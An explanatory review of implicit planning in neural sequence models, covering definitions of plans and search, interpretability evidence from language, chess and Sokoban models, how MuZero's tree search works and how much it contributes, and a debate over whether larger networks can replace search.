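# Implicit planning in large sequence models: does scale produce planning without explicit search?

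## What would it mean for a model to plan without searching?

Implicit planning, which some papers call latent planning, is planning that a neural network does within its ordinary computation, without an external search program or a written plan. For example, if a language model is given the words "Someone who handles financial records is", the natural continuation is "an accountant". The model writes one word at a time, so it has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". "A" is much more common than "an" in English, and the only good reason to choose "an" here is the word that comes after it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested models on sentences like this and found that larger models get "an" right far more often than small ones.

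A model can correctly write "an" before "accountant" in at least two ways, both of which produce the same sentence. It may already represent "accountant" internally, and that representation may make "an" more likely. Or the training text may have paired financial records with "an" so often that the model produces the article by association, without representing "accountant" until it has to produce the next word.

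MuZero, a game-playing program, plans by explicit search. It generates possible futures, scores them and picks a move, and anyone can inspect the procedure. A language model answering in a single step has no such procedure. It is much harder to establish whether its network does something comparable anyway, and whether larger networks do more of it, partly because researchers mean different things by "planning".

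### How a transformer produces a word

A sequence model takes an ordered list of items and predicts something from it, usually the next item. In a language model, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the phrase "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and less to every other token. A program picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

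Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position separately (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Activations are the numbers that the layers compute for a particular text. They change with every input, whereas the parameters, which are set during training, stay the same. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, ending in a probability for every possible next token.

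In a language model, each position can read from earlier positions but not later ones. So if a model chooses a rhyme at the end of a poem's first line, the choice must be stored in the activations at or before that point, where later positions can read it and researchers can look for it. Game-playing transformers can have a different layout. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a network in which each of the 64 squares takes the place of a token, information flows between squares in any direction, and one pass gives a probability for every legal move.

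A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a model spends constant time on each token. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that such a system cannot do principled reasoning by itself. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, accept that the argument applies to implicit planning, but reply that people also have limited planning abilities and still plan ahead when they speak. They add that shaping a line of verse towards a rhyme doesn't take much planning. Their reply seems right as far as it goes. A fixed number of layers limits how much a model can plan in one pass but doesn't rule out planning.

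### Working out an answer and already having it

Two terms from reinforcement learning (training by reward) come up constantly. A policy gives each possible next action a probability. A value is a prediction of how well things will go from here. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, write the value of a policy, given the history of observations h up to time t, as

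v(h_t) = E[G_t | h_t], where G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

Here R is the reward at each step, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is at most 1, with lower values making distant rewards count for less. A language model's next-token probabilities are a policy in this sense, with tokens as the actions.

A system can work out a choice when it needs one, or it can learn the choice beforehand. The first is called decision-time planning, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives MuZero as an example. The paper contrasts this with background planning, where an agent uses a model of its environment between actions to improve its later decisions. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), decision-time planning takes more computation but lets the agent adapt to states unlike those in its training and recover from errors in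 its policy.

A model that plans and one that merely reacts can behave identically. According to a footnote in *Value Iteration Networks* (2016), a reactive policy could in principle learn the best action for every task, given a rich enough representation and training data that covers all the cases. No training set covers all the cases in chess or language, so a network that does well on new ones must be doing more than recalling answers, but it needn't be planning. Jenner and colleagues give the example of the knight fork, a double attack that a network could learn to play from its geometry on the board, without considering any later move. A large collection of such heuristics is the main rival explanation for nearly every apparent case of implicit planning.

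Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a deep network that has been trained to imitate a planner, and does so almost perfectly, because it contains no visible look-ahead. They preferred to define planning by its effects, and looked for an agent that handles new situations, learns from relatively little data and does better with extra computation time. Most later work has instead examined what happens inside the network.

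### Plans, search and look-ahead

The most careful definitions come from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024). Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The paper defines a plan as just a sequence of future actions, and calls a plan causally represented under two conditions. First, a simple model m can read the plan from the network's current internal state z_t. Given z_t and a hypothetical future state of the puzzle s_k, m(z_t, s_k) is approximately the action a_k that the network will take there. Second, if an experimenter edits z_t so that m reads off a different action, the network's later behaviour changes to match.

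Search is a stronger notion. Their definition requires the network to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate the predicted outcome of each and select the plan with the highest value. The evaluation can be rough, and the network needn't simulate the world exactly.

A system looks ahead if it represents specific future steps and uses them to make its present choice. It needs to consider only one line of play, so look-ahead is a weaker condition than comparing alternatives. Jenner and colleagues note that they looked for look-ahead along a single line and did not test whether the network compares several. A model that chooses "an" because it already represents "accountant" as an upcoming word would be looking ahead, even if it never compared "accountant" with "bookkeeper".

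A model can also have a plan that causally affects its behavior without having done any planning. Suppose a delivery robot has a fixed route stored in memory. A simple program can read the route, and editing the memory sends the robot elsewhere, so the robot meets both parts of the definition even though it never worked out the route. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) adds a requirement that excludes such cases. Under its definition, an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The second condition is the most demanding and the hardest to find evidence for.

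For language models Hanna and Ameisen propose two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of some planned token or concept, and that representation must do two things:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce the planned token at a later position.
- **Backward planning:** it causes the model to produce a context that licenses the planned token, that is, words into which the token fits.

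In the opening example, the representation of "accountant" has to cause the model to write both "accountant" and the "an" before it. The paper's example of failure is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well have a representation of Austin active by the time it reads "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin". That satisfies the forward planning condition. But predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital of Texas, so the Austin representation probably does nothing to produce that word, and the example fails the backward planning condition.

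Other groups use slightly different criteria. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) contrast planning with improvisation, where the model picks the rhyme or the answer only when it reaches that point in the text. They test whether suppressing an early representation of a later token changes the very next token, changes at least one of the tokens in between, and removes the later token from the output. Maar and colleagues also require that the words in between make the planned word more likely. This matters because an intervention can easily change the middle of a sentence without making any particular later word more likely.

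This discussion concerns plans that stay in the model's activations. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought), the plan is part of the output, and Maar and colleagues class it as explicit.

### Reading the future off a model

An observer may be able to predict a model's later words from its present activations even if the model did not plan them. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. From its activations at "4", one could very likely predict the next ten numbers, yet the model needs only a rule for adding two, applied afresh at each step. The later numbers are predictable because the current one determines them, and no representation of "14" plays a role in producing "6".

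Some researchers take a more permissive view. *ParaScopes* (2025) starts from a "decodability hypothesis", which counts recoverable information about upcoming text as evidence of planning, whatever the mechanism. Its experiments recovered the equivalent of five or more tokens of future context from small models. This shows that the models' activations contain information about later text, but the even-numbers example is a reason to hesitate before calling that planning, even limited planning.

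The worry also applies beyond toy sequences. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal, and trained a small network to predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For one model, Llama-3 8B, the network had an F1 score between 0.6 and 0.7 (1 is perfect) when choosing among four animals. Then they replaced those activations, at every layer, with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, the story switched to that other animal less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change. The activations contained information about the upcoming animal, but that information had little influence on what the model wrote.

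Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguish between a "planning-compatible representation" and a "causally active planning site". A planning-compatible representation is a place in the network where the coming rhyme can be decoded much better than elsewhere. A causally active planning site is one where swapping the activations redirects the rhyme. In two of the three largest models they tested, the line break of a couplet was a planning-compatible representation but clearly not a causally active planning site. They suggest that in such cases attention copies information about the rhyme word to the line break, but later computation doesn't use that copy.

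### The methods and their limits

Behavioural evidence is the easiest to collect. A model rhymes, picks the right article, or solves new puzzles. Such behaviour shows that some mechanism produces the right result, but Bush and colleagues warn that mechanisms other than planning could produce the same behaviour in the Sokoban agents.

A probe is a small model trained to predict something, such as a future move, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can extract. A flexible enough probe may compute the answer itself, so researchers keep probes simple and add baselines. Jenner and colleagues trained the same probe on a copy of their chess network with random parameters, and Bush and colleagues trained theirs on the raw puzzle board. If predictions from the real network's activations are much better than the baseline, the network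 has contributed something to them, but a probe can't show whether the network itself uses that information.

To find that out, an experimenter has to intervene in the network. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the activations from the second run into the first, and watches the output. A large change means that the part carried information that mattered and that differed between the two inputs. The result depends heavily on the second input. Jenner and colleagues picked altered chess positions that changed their network's preferred move while barely affecting a weaker network, so that look-ahead would detect the difference but shallow heuristics would not. A null result also needs care, because if the network keeps the same information in several places, replacing one copy may do nothing.

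Ablation removes a component, typically by setting its activations to zero. If performance falls, the network needed the component for something, but damage to almost any part of a network can lower performance without revealing much about what that part does. Hanna and Ameisen therefore repeated their interventions on randomly chosen features. A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for a recognisable concept, such as the word "accountant". Researchers find features using an auxiliary model that only approximates the original, and Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Failing to find a planning feature is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't planning.

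Steering adds to the activations instead of removing from them. Maar and colleagues average the activations at a chosen position over many lines that end in one rhyme, then do the same for a second rhyme. They subtract the first average from the second, multiply the difference by 1.5, and add the result at that single position while the model writes. If the next line now ends in the second rhyme, the position can control the rhyme. If the words leading up to the rhyme also change to suit it, that is evidence of backward planning too.

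But steering can mislead. If it is too strong, the output becomes incoherent, and the disappearance of a planned word then proves little. Nainani and colleagues label such cases "can't say". Successfully steering a model with an artificial plan also doesn't show that the model would have formed one unprompted, so experiments that suppress a naturally occurring representation provide stronger evidence on that point. The position of the steering also matters a great deal. Steering on the last word of a poem's first line may simply alter the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with. The model could then use that altered record to choose a rhyme when it reaches the end of the second line, without having planned anything.

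### Three claims that get run together

"The model plans" can mean that it acts as if it planned, that it represents future steps, or that it compares alternatives. Behaviour alone can establish that a model acts as if it planned. Finding representations of future steps requires probes, and such a finding supports a claim about planning only if an intervention shows that the representation affects what the model does now. Comparing alternatives is search, and establishing it requires evidence of competing plans and some sign that the network evaluates them and picks one.

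People easily slide from saying that a model has a plan to saying that it searches. Taufeeque and colleagues report strong evidence of a causally represented plan in their Sokoban network, but very little evidence of search. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", Lindsey and colleagues find features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active before the second line begins. Having two candidates active looks more like search than having one, but the model could be holding both simply because both rhyme, with the stronger one determining which word it writes. On Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, the model isn't searching unless it also predicts how each option would turn out.

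### What "scale" can mean

Jurafsky and Martin write that a language model's performance depends mainly on its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation spent on training. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. Their textbook also reports a finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that the best use of a computing budget is to increase parameters and data each roughly in proportion to the square root of the budget, so a hundredfold budget calls for about ten times the parameters and ten times the data. A larger model that plans better may therefore also have been trained on more data and with more computation.

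Depth limits how many dependent steps of reasoning a model can fit into a single pass, because each layer can build on the results of the one before. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in depth, so the number of layers matters separately for planning. The chess network of Jenner and colleagues has 109 million parameters in 15 layers. Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban network has only 1.29 million parameters, but it runs its three main layers three times for every move, which gives it nine layers of computation in sequence. It also solves more levels when it runs for extra steps before its first move. This gain comes from more computation in an unchanged network, so it is not evidence about the effect of making the network bigger.

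## How does MuZero plan, and how much does its search contribute?

DeepMind's MuZero uses explicit search to play board games and video games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, also searched, but its designers gave it the rules of each game, so it could work out exactly which position follows a move. MuZero learns the consequences of moves from its own play. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) reported in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

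Researchers can directly measure what explicit search adds by switching it off, during training or afterwards, and seeing how much worse the agent gets. Without search, the network picks its move in a single pass.

### The learned model

MuZero's network has three parts. The encoder h (unrelated to the history h_t in the previous section) turns the observations so far into a hidden state s^0 = h(o_1, …, o_t), which is a block of numbers. In Go, the observations are the last eight board positions. In Atari, they are the last 32 screen frames and the actions taken.

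The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state: r^k, s^k = g(s^{k−1}, a^k). The superscript k counts imagined steps, and t counts real ones. MuZero can apply g three times to predict where three moves would lead without playing them.

The prediction function f computes a policy and a value from any hidden state: p^k, v^k = f(s^k). Applied to s^0, it gives a probability for each move in the real position. MuZero could play the most probable move without searching, as it does in several of the experiments below.

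Training adjusts the hidden state only to improve the predictions of rewards, values and policies, so the state doesn't have to resemble the board or the screen. In a video game, it can leave out background clouds that never affect the score, but it has to include a ball a few pixels wide if the score depends on it.

Grimm and colleagues gave this idea a formal definition in 2020 and called it value equivalence. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns values to states. The Bellman update of v at a state s is

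(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)],

where r is the reward for acting on π in s, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is the discount on later rewards. A model is value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of value functions, if computing this update inside the model gives the same answer as computing it in the real environment, for every policy and every function in the two sets. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, fewer and fewer models qualify as the sets grow, until only the true dynamics are left. A small model can therefore be good enough for a limited range of policies even if it would be hopeless at generating realistic screens. The variant closest to MuZero's training is proper value equivalence, which requires the model to give each policy in the set its true long-run value.

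Value equivalence is defined relative to a set of policies. A model could be accurate for the policies MuZero has been using and wrong for every other policy, and still count as value equivalent for the policies it has been using. That would be a serious limitation for planning, which is meant to find a better policy than the current one.

### One search, step by step

Before each move, MuZero builds a tree whose nodes are hidden states and whose branches are actions, with the current position at the root. Each branch stores its visit count, N(s,a), the average return found after taking it, Q(s,a), and its prior probability under the policy, P(s,a). MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and each simulation has three stages.

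In selection, the search starts at the root and moves down the tree, at each node taking the action with the highest score under a rule called pUCT:

score(a) = Q(s,a) + P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)) · C,

with C = c_1 + log((Σ_b N(s,b) + c_2 + 1) / c_2).

The sum runs over all actions b available at that node, so it equals the node's visit count so far. Schrittwieser and colleagues set c_1 to 1.25 and c_2 to 19,652, which keeps C close to 1.25 until a node has thousands of visits. Q is higher for actions that have turned out well. The other term is a bonus that is larger for actions to which the policy gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the action's visit count, N(s,a), grows.

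When selection reaches an action not yet tried from the current node, expansion adds one new node to the tree. The search applies g once to get the new hidden state and reward, and f once to get the policy and value. It uses the value prediction v^l at the new node, l steps below the root, to estimate the return from that point on, instead of playing random moves to the end of the game as older forms of Monte Carlo tree search do.

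Backup then carries the result towards the root. For the node at depth k on the path, the return is

G^k = r^{k+1} + γ r^{k+2} + … + γ^{l−k−1} r^l + γ^{l−k} v^l,

the predicted rewards from there to the new node plus the discounted value at the end. Each branch on the path adds its return to its running average Q and adds one to N. Since scores in different games have very different sizes, MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the highest and lowest values in the tree.

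After the last simulation, MuZero turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^{1/T} / Σ_b N(b)^{1/T}.

MuZero draws its move from π. The temperature T controls how much of the probability goes to the most visited action. At T = 1, each action's probability equals its share of the visits. This procedure is search in the full sense defined in the previous section.

AlphaZero removes illegal moves at every node of its search tree. MuZero removes them only at the root, because it has access to the real game only there. Below the root, it relies on the network having learned to give illegal moves almost no probability, and its search can continue past the end of the game.

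### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose MuZero is playing a one-player box puzzle and can push the box, walk round it, or step back. The only reward is 1 for solving the puzzle, with no discount, so values are estimated chances of success and the example skips the rescaling. The policy gives pushing a probability of 0.5, walking round 0.3 and stepping back 0.2, so without search MuZero would most likely push.

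Before any visits, all three scores are zero, and in this example the tie goes to the move with the highest prior. The first simulation therefore tries pushing and gets a value of 0.4. In the second, pushing scores 0.4 + 0.5 × (1/2) × 1.25 = 0.71, against 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.38 for walking round, so the search pushes again and goes one move deeper. The predicted value there is 0, as it might be if the box were stuck in a corner, and the average for pushing falls to 0.2.

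In the third simulation, pushing scores 0.2 + 0.5 × (√2/3) × 1.25 = 0.49 and walking round scores 0.3 × √2 × 1.25 = 0.53, so the search switches to walking round. Walking round returns 0.6 on its first visit, 0.8 on its second and 0.7 on every later one, and it keeps the highest score through the tenth and last simulation.

| Move | Prior from the policy | Visits | Average value | Share of visits |
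|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Walk round | 0.3 | 8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Step back | 0.2 | 0 | none | 0 |

The search selected a different move from the one the policy ranked first. It never tried stepping back, which might have been the best move. With more simulations, the bonus for stepping back would eventually have grown large enough for the search to try it.

The shares in the last column then become the policy's training target. The policy loss is the cross-entropy −Σ_a π(a) log p(a), which here starts at 1.10. If a training step changes the policy's probabilities to 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, the loss falls to 0.79, and walking round now has the highest probability. The next time MuZero reaches a similar position, its search starts from this better policy and can use its simulations to improve on it further.

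### The search as a teacher

The full loss covers the real position and K imagined steps after it:

L(θ) = Σ_{k=0}^{K} [ D_v(v^k, z_{t+k}) + D_p(p^k, π_{t+k}) + D_r(r^k, u_{t+k}) ] + c‖θ‖².

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and D_v, D_p and D_r measure how far the predicted value, policy and reward are from their targets. The target u is the reward MuZero received, π is the visit distribution from the search it ran at that point in the game, and z is the value target. The last term discourages large parameters. Schrittwieser and colleagues used K = 5, so in training the network starts from a real observation and applies g five times, using the moves MuZero actually played.

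In board games, the value target z is the final result. In Atari, z combines ten steps of real rewards with the search's estimate of the value at the tenth step, so the search supplies part of the value target as well as the policy target. No term in the loss compares the hidden state with the observations.

Throughout training, MuZero distills the results of its search into its network. The network and search together produce better move probabilities than the network alone, and the network learns to give these probabilities directly. To test how much this mattered on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the network but replaced MuZero's training with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action without searching. The new agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. MuZero learned to play well even with only six simulations per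 move, fewer than the eight actions available.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied how much MuZero searched after training. In Go, it kept improving with up to ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as much as in training, and it matched a version of AlphaZero that searched with the true rules. In Atari, the gains were slight and stopped at around 100 simulations. With a single simulation, which amounts to playing from the policy, MuZero still did well across the games. The researchers suggested that the policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search".

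### Removing the search one use at a time

MuZero uses search to compute learning targets, to choose moves in the games it trains on, and to choose moves in the final test. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied these three uses separately on eight tasks. The tasks were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero; Minipacman, a simplified Pacman with randomly generated mazes; Sokoban; 9×9 Go; and three simulated control problems, in which the agent swings up a double pendulum (Acrobot), makes a cheetah-like figure run (Cheetah) or makes a humanoid figure stand (Humanoid).

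The minimal agent looked only one step ahead to compute its learning targets and always acted from the policy without searching. On a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 100 is the full MuZero, its median score across the tasks was 46.7. Using the full tree search only to compute learning targets raised the median to 68.5, and using it only to choose moves during training raised it to 66.7. An agent that did both, but acted from the policy alone in the test, reached 90.3, and searching in the test as well added the remaining 9.7 points.

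The medians conceal large differences between the tasks, which are ranked here by how well the agent did without search in the test:

| Task | Both, but no search in the test | Search for targets only | Search for training moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 100.3 | 91.9 | 109.4 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 67.6 | 104.9 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 46.0 | 57.7 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 |
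| Humanoid | 87.7 | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | 48.8 | 34.5 |
| Acrobot | 32.6 | −0.1 | 27.7 |
| Median | 90.3 | 68.5 | 66.7 |

In six of the eight tasks, an agent trained with search lost little or nothing when it stopped searching. The exceptions were Acrobot and Go. Against Pachi, a strong amateur-level Go program, MuZero won 72% of its games with search and 40% without. Sokoban's score of 88.1 understates the loss from removing search, because the full agent solved 97% of the levels and the policy alone solved 85%, which means it failed about five times as often without search.

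Deep search matters less for training MuZero than one might expect. Hamrick and colleagues limited MuZero's search tree to a depth of one, two, three or five steps during training, then tested the policy alone. The limit made little difference in most tasks. Deeper trees helped in Sokoban and Go, but a two-step tree still gave reasonable results in both. In Minipacman, deeper trees made performance worse.

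These agents still took account of consequences more than two steps ahead, because the value prediction at the end of a two-step tree summarises what is likely to happen much later. That prediction improves during training. Each round of shallow search builds on a policy and a value function that earlier rounds have improved, so information about distant consequences can spread back to earlier states over many rounds.

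Extra search after training did little to improve scores. With 625 simulations per move, the median score over the seven tasks other than Go was 4.7 points below the baseline. Errors in the learned model could explain this, so Hamrick and colleagues replaced the model with a perfect simulator of each environment. That raised the median by only about 2 points. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator for that game revealed information that the screen doesn't show, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

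They also replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. This search ignores the policy and picks the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed, even with the perfect simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five steps of this search are enough to try each one once. With five steps, the agent did much worse than it would have by just following its policy. Since the simulator made no mistakes, the errors had to come from the value predictions for moves that the policy rarely makes.

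To test whether planning helps in unfamiliar situations, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 fixed mazes and then tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model improved their scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, but using more simulations lowered them sharply. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still did far worse than agents trained on the new kind of maze.

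### How good is the learned model?

The breadth-first result suggests that MuZero's search works only with guidance from its policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined this dependence by measuring the learned model's errors. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually produced.

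The predictions were almost perfect one step ahead, but errors grew with every further step, even for the policy that had generated the training data. Errors were also larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made very inaccurate predictions about the better policies that the same agents learned later. A search can't find a better policy if its model doesn't predict that the policy is better, however long the search runs. MuZero's training aims at value equivalence, but the resulting model achieves it only roughly, and mostly for behaviour close to the agent's own.

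He and colleagues then tested planning with and without the policy's guidance. In the unguided version, every action had the same prior. To isolate the model, they also removed the value network and estimated values by playing random moves inside the model. The unguided search partly worked in Cart Pole, though much less well than the same search with the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy's prior restored, planning did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than the true dynamics would have allowed. In Breakout, it did no better than the policy.

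In a conventional search with correct rules, a good prior directs effort to promising moves, and with a bad one the search needs more simulations. In MuZero, the prior also keeps the search where the model is accurate. He and colleagues checked this in Cart Pole and found smaller prediction errors in the lines of play explored under the policy's guidance than in those explored without it.

Removing the value network makes this test harsher than the conditions MuZero normally runs under. In the same three environments, the complete agent played substantially better than its policy alone throughout training, though He and colleagues point out that the value network may account for much of that gain. Their results therefore show that the model cannot support a search on its own, but the full system, with its policy and value network, still gains from searching.

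In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined how the system copes with such a poor model. They trained MuZero together with a decoder, an extra network that turns hidden states back into boards or screens. The decoder didn't change playing strength much overall. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few imagined steps but had blurred by the twentieth. The decoded Atari screens were worse, especially for small moving objects, and in Breakout the ball was often missing.

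A branch's Q is a mean over many predictions, and this averaging offset some of the error in Go, where individual errors ran in both directions and largely cancelled. In Pong the predictions erred consistently in one direction, so averaging did not help, although the errors stayed bounded. Larger searches therefore improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, which the agent already played perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, searches of several thousand simulations lowered the score.

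Guei and colleagues also argue theoretically that the search still converges on the best move if the average error tends to zero. The argument depends mostly on that assumption, and their own results for Pong show that it doesn't always hold. The results for large searches agree with those of Schrittwieser and colleagues and of Hamrick and colleagues in showing that long searches improve play in board games, where the learned model is at its best.

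### Training without a deep search

If a shallow search trains the policy well enough in most tasks, an agent with a better way of learning from one-step look-ahead might not need tree search. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) built such an agent, Muesli. It learns a model like MuZero's, but looks only one step ahead when updating its policy, and always acts directly from that policy. With a network similar in size to MuZero's, it reached a median of 1,041% of human performance on the 57 Atari games. A version of MuZero trained on the same amount of play reached 1,047%, a difference well within the margin of error.

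A difference in training may explain why this result differs from the score of 46.7 that Hamrick and colleagues found for one-step planning. Their minimal agent also trained its model to predict only one step ahead, whereas Muesli's model learns to predict five. Muesli got worse when Hessel and colleagues cut that to one, and worse still when the model no longer had to predict future policies. Learning to predict several steps ahead therefore helped Muesli even though it never searched that far, probably because the model's training also shapes the layers that the policy uses.

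The results in Go were again different. Muesli learned 9×9 Go through self-play and won about 75% of its games against Pachi. Hessel and colleagues knew of no earlier system that had done this from self-play without deep search. Muesli still played worse than an agent that used tree search in both training and play, but adding search only at test time closed part of the gap.

Network size affected which method scored higher. With a smaller network, an agent using full tree search scored lower on Atari than Muesli, and limiting the depth of its search improved its score. Hessel and colleagues suggest that the smaller model wasn't accurate enough to support deep search. A bigger network can therefore improve both the policy that might replace search and the model that search depends on.

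The search in Atari has not reached its limit either. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) let MuZero treat a likely run of up to three actions as a single branch, so the same number of simulations reached further ahead. The mean score on 26 Atari games rose from 923% to 1,054% of human performance. The agent also used these runs when learning and playing, so deeper search may not account for the whole gain.

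### The policy on its own

When search is switched off at test time, any planning that MuZero's policy does must be implicit. The policy's training is unusually well suited to producing such planning, because its targets come from an explicit planner. Its scores without search show how much of the benefit of search a network's parameters can capture, but not whether the network has learned to look ahead.

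A policy could score well with the search switched off for any of three reasons. The task may never have needed planning, a possibility that Hamrick and colleagues raise about their own tasks. They also suggest that many popular test environments demand little sophisticated reasoning. The policy may instead have learned to associate types of position with the moves that search tends to choose there, a problem that Guez and colleagues raise about networks that imitate planners. Or the policy may work through later moves internally.

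Sokoban is the most interesting case because the policy alone still solved 85% of the levels. When the agent acts from its policy, it uses only the encoder and the prediction function, not the dynamics function. The Sokoban encoder might still look ahead, but its 11 convolutional layers limit how far. Showing that it does would take the probes and interventions described earlier, which none of these studies applied to the policy.

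He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies, and less through search. Muesli's gains from predicting five steps ahead fit that idea. If it is right, the layers that choose the current move could contain information about future steps, though the policy might not use it.

The comparison with language models is also limited because MuZero's policy learns from the results of searches, while a language model in its initial training learns to predict the next word of existing text. MuZero's ability to learn from search therefore gives little reason to expect that a language model would acquire a planning procedure without any search to learn from.

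The losses in Go and Acrobot show that those networks had not learned everything that search could add. Hamrick and colleagues varied the search but kept network size fixed within each task, so their experiments don't show whether a larger policy network would have made up the difference.

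## Can a larger network replace search?

Commenters on a blog post about language models debated whether a larger MuZero could do without its search. Experiments on chess and the board game Hex provide some quantitative evidence.

### The argument over MuZero

In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether simply enlarging language models like GPT-3 could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). As background, he claimed that neural networks are poorly suited to some kinds of computation, such as Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero's engineers programmed its tree search rather than leaving a network to discover it during training. A recurrent network could in principle emulate any algorithm, but Byrnes guessed that emulating tree search this way might be a million times less efficient than running purpose-written code. He also argued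 that a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how long it can deliberate, whereas a person who is stuck can keep thinking. He held these views with very low confidence, and in 2023 he added a note telling readers not to assume that he still agreed with the post.

One commenter offered MuZero as a counterexample. Another, username LGS, pointed out that MuZero has tree search built in. The writer Gwern Branwen then defended the counterexample at length. His reply cites experiments published in 2021, so it dates from that year or later.

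Gwern said that MuZero's search isn't really Monte Carlo tree search, because it doesn't play random moves to the end of the game, and that other planning algorithms could use the same learned model. Both points are fair, but neither helps much in deciding whether a larger network can replace search, because a program outside the network still runs the search in either case.

He next argued that networks can plan without an outside program, citing TreeQN, a network whose layers build and evaluate a small tree of possible futures and are all trained together. TreeQN is good evidence against the million-fold penalty, and Byrnes said it made him want to tone down his claim. But he also noticed that people had deliberately written the tree into TreeQN's code. The example therefore shows that network operations can carry out a tree search with a reasonable amount of computation, but not that an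 ordinary network would learn to do so.

Gwern then argued that matching the results of tree search doesn't require planning at all. He said that the policy network is already very strong on its own, and bet that a larger MuZero's policy could match anything MuZero does with search, given "another order or three of compute" (ten to a thousand times as much).

LGS correctly objected that the MuZero paper never tests the policy without search on Go or chess. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the policy alone on Atari games, where it performed well, but their board-game results all involve search. LGS added that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, was not very strong without search, and that MuZero's policy plays worse than a strong amateur program in the 9×9 Go experiments of Hamrick and colleagues.

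*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Elo ratings predict players' results against each other, and a lead of 400 points means scoring about ten points for every one the opponent scores. The version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui was rated 3,144. Gwern was therefore right that the policy was strong, since the network alone played almost as well as a program that had beaten a professional. But it would still have lost practically every game to the same network with search.

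Gwern also described search as correcting occasional blind spots, where the network rates a move highly but looking a few steps ahead shows it to be a mistake. That may well be accurate, but occasional corrections can matter a lot because a single bad move can lose a game of Go or chess. A search that changes only one or two moves per game could still add hundreds of rating points.

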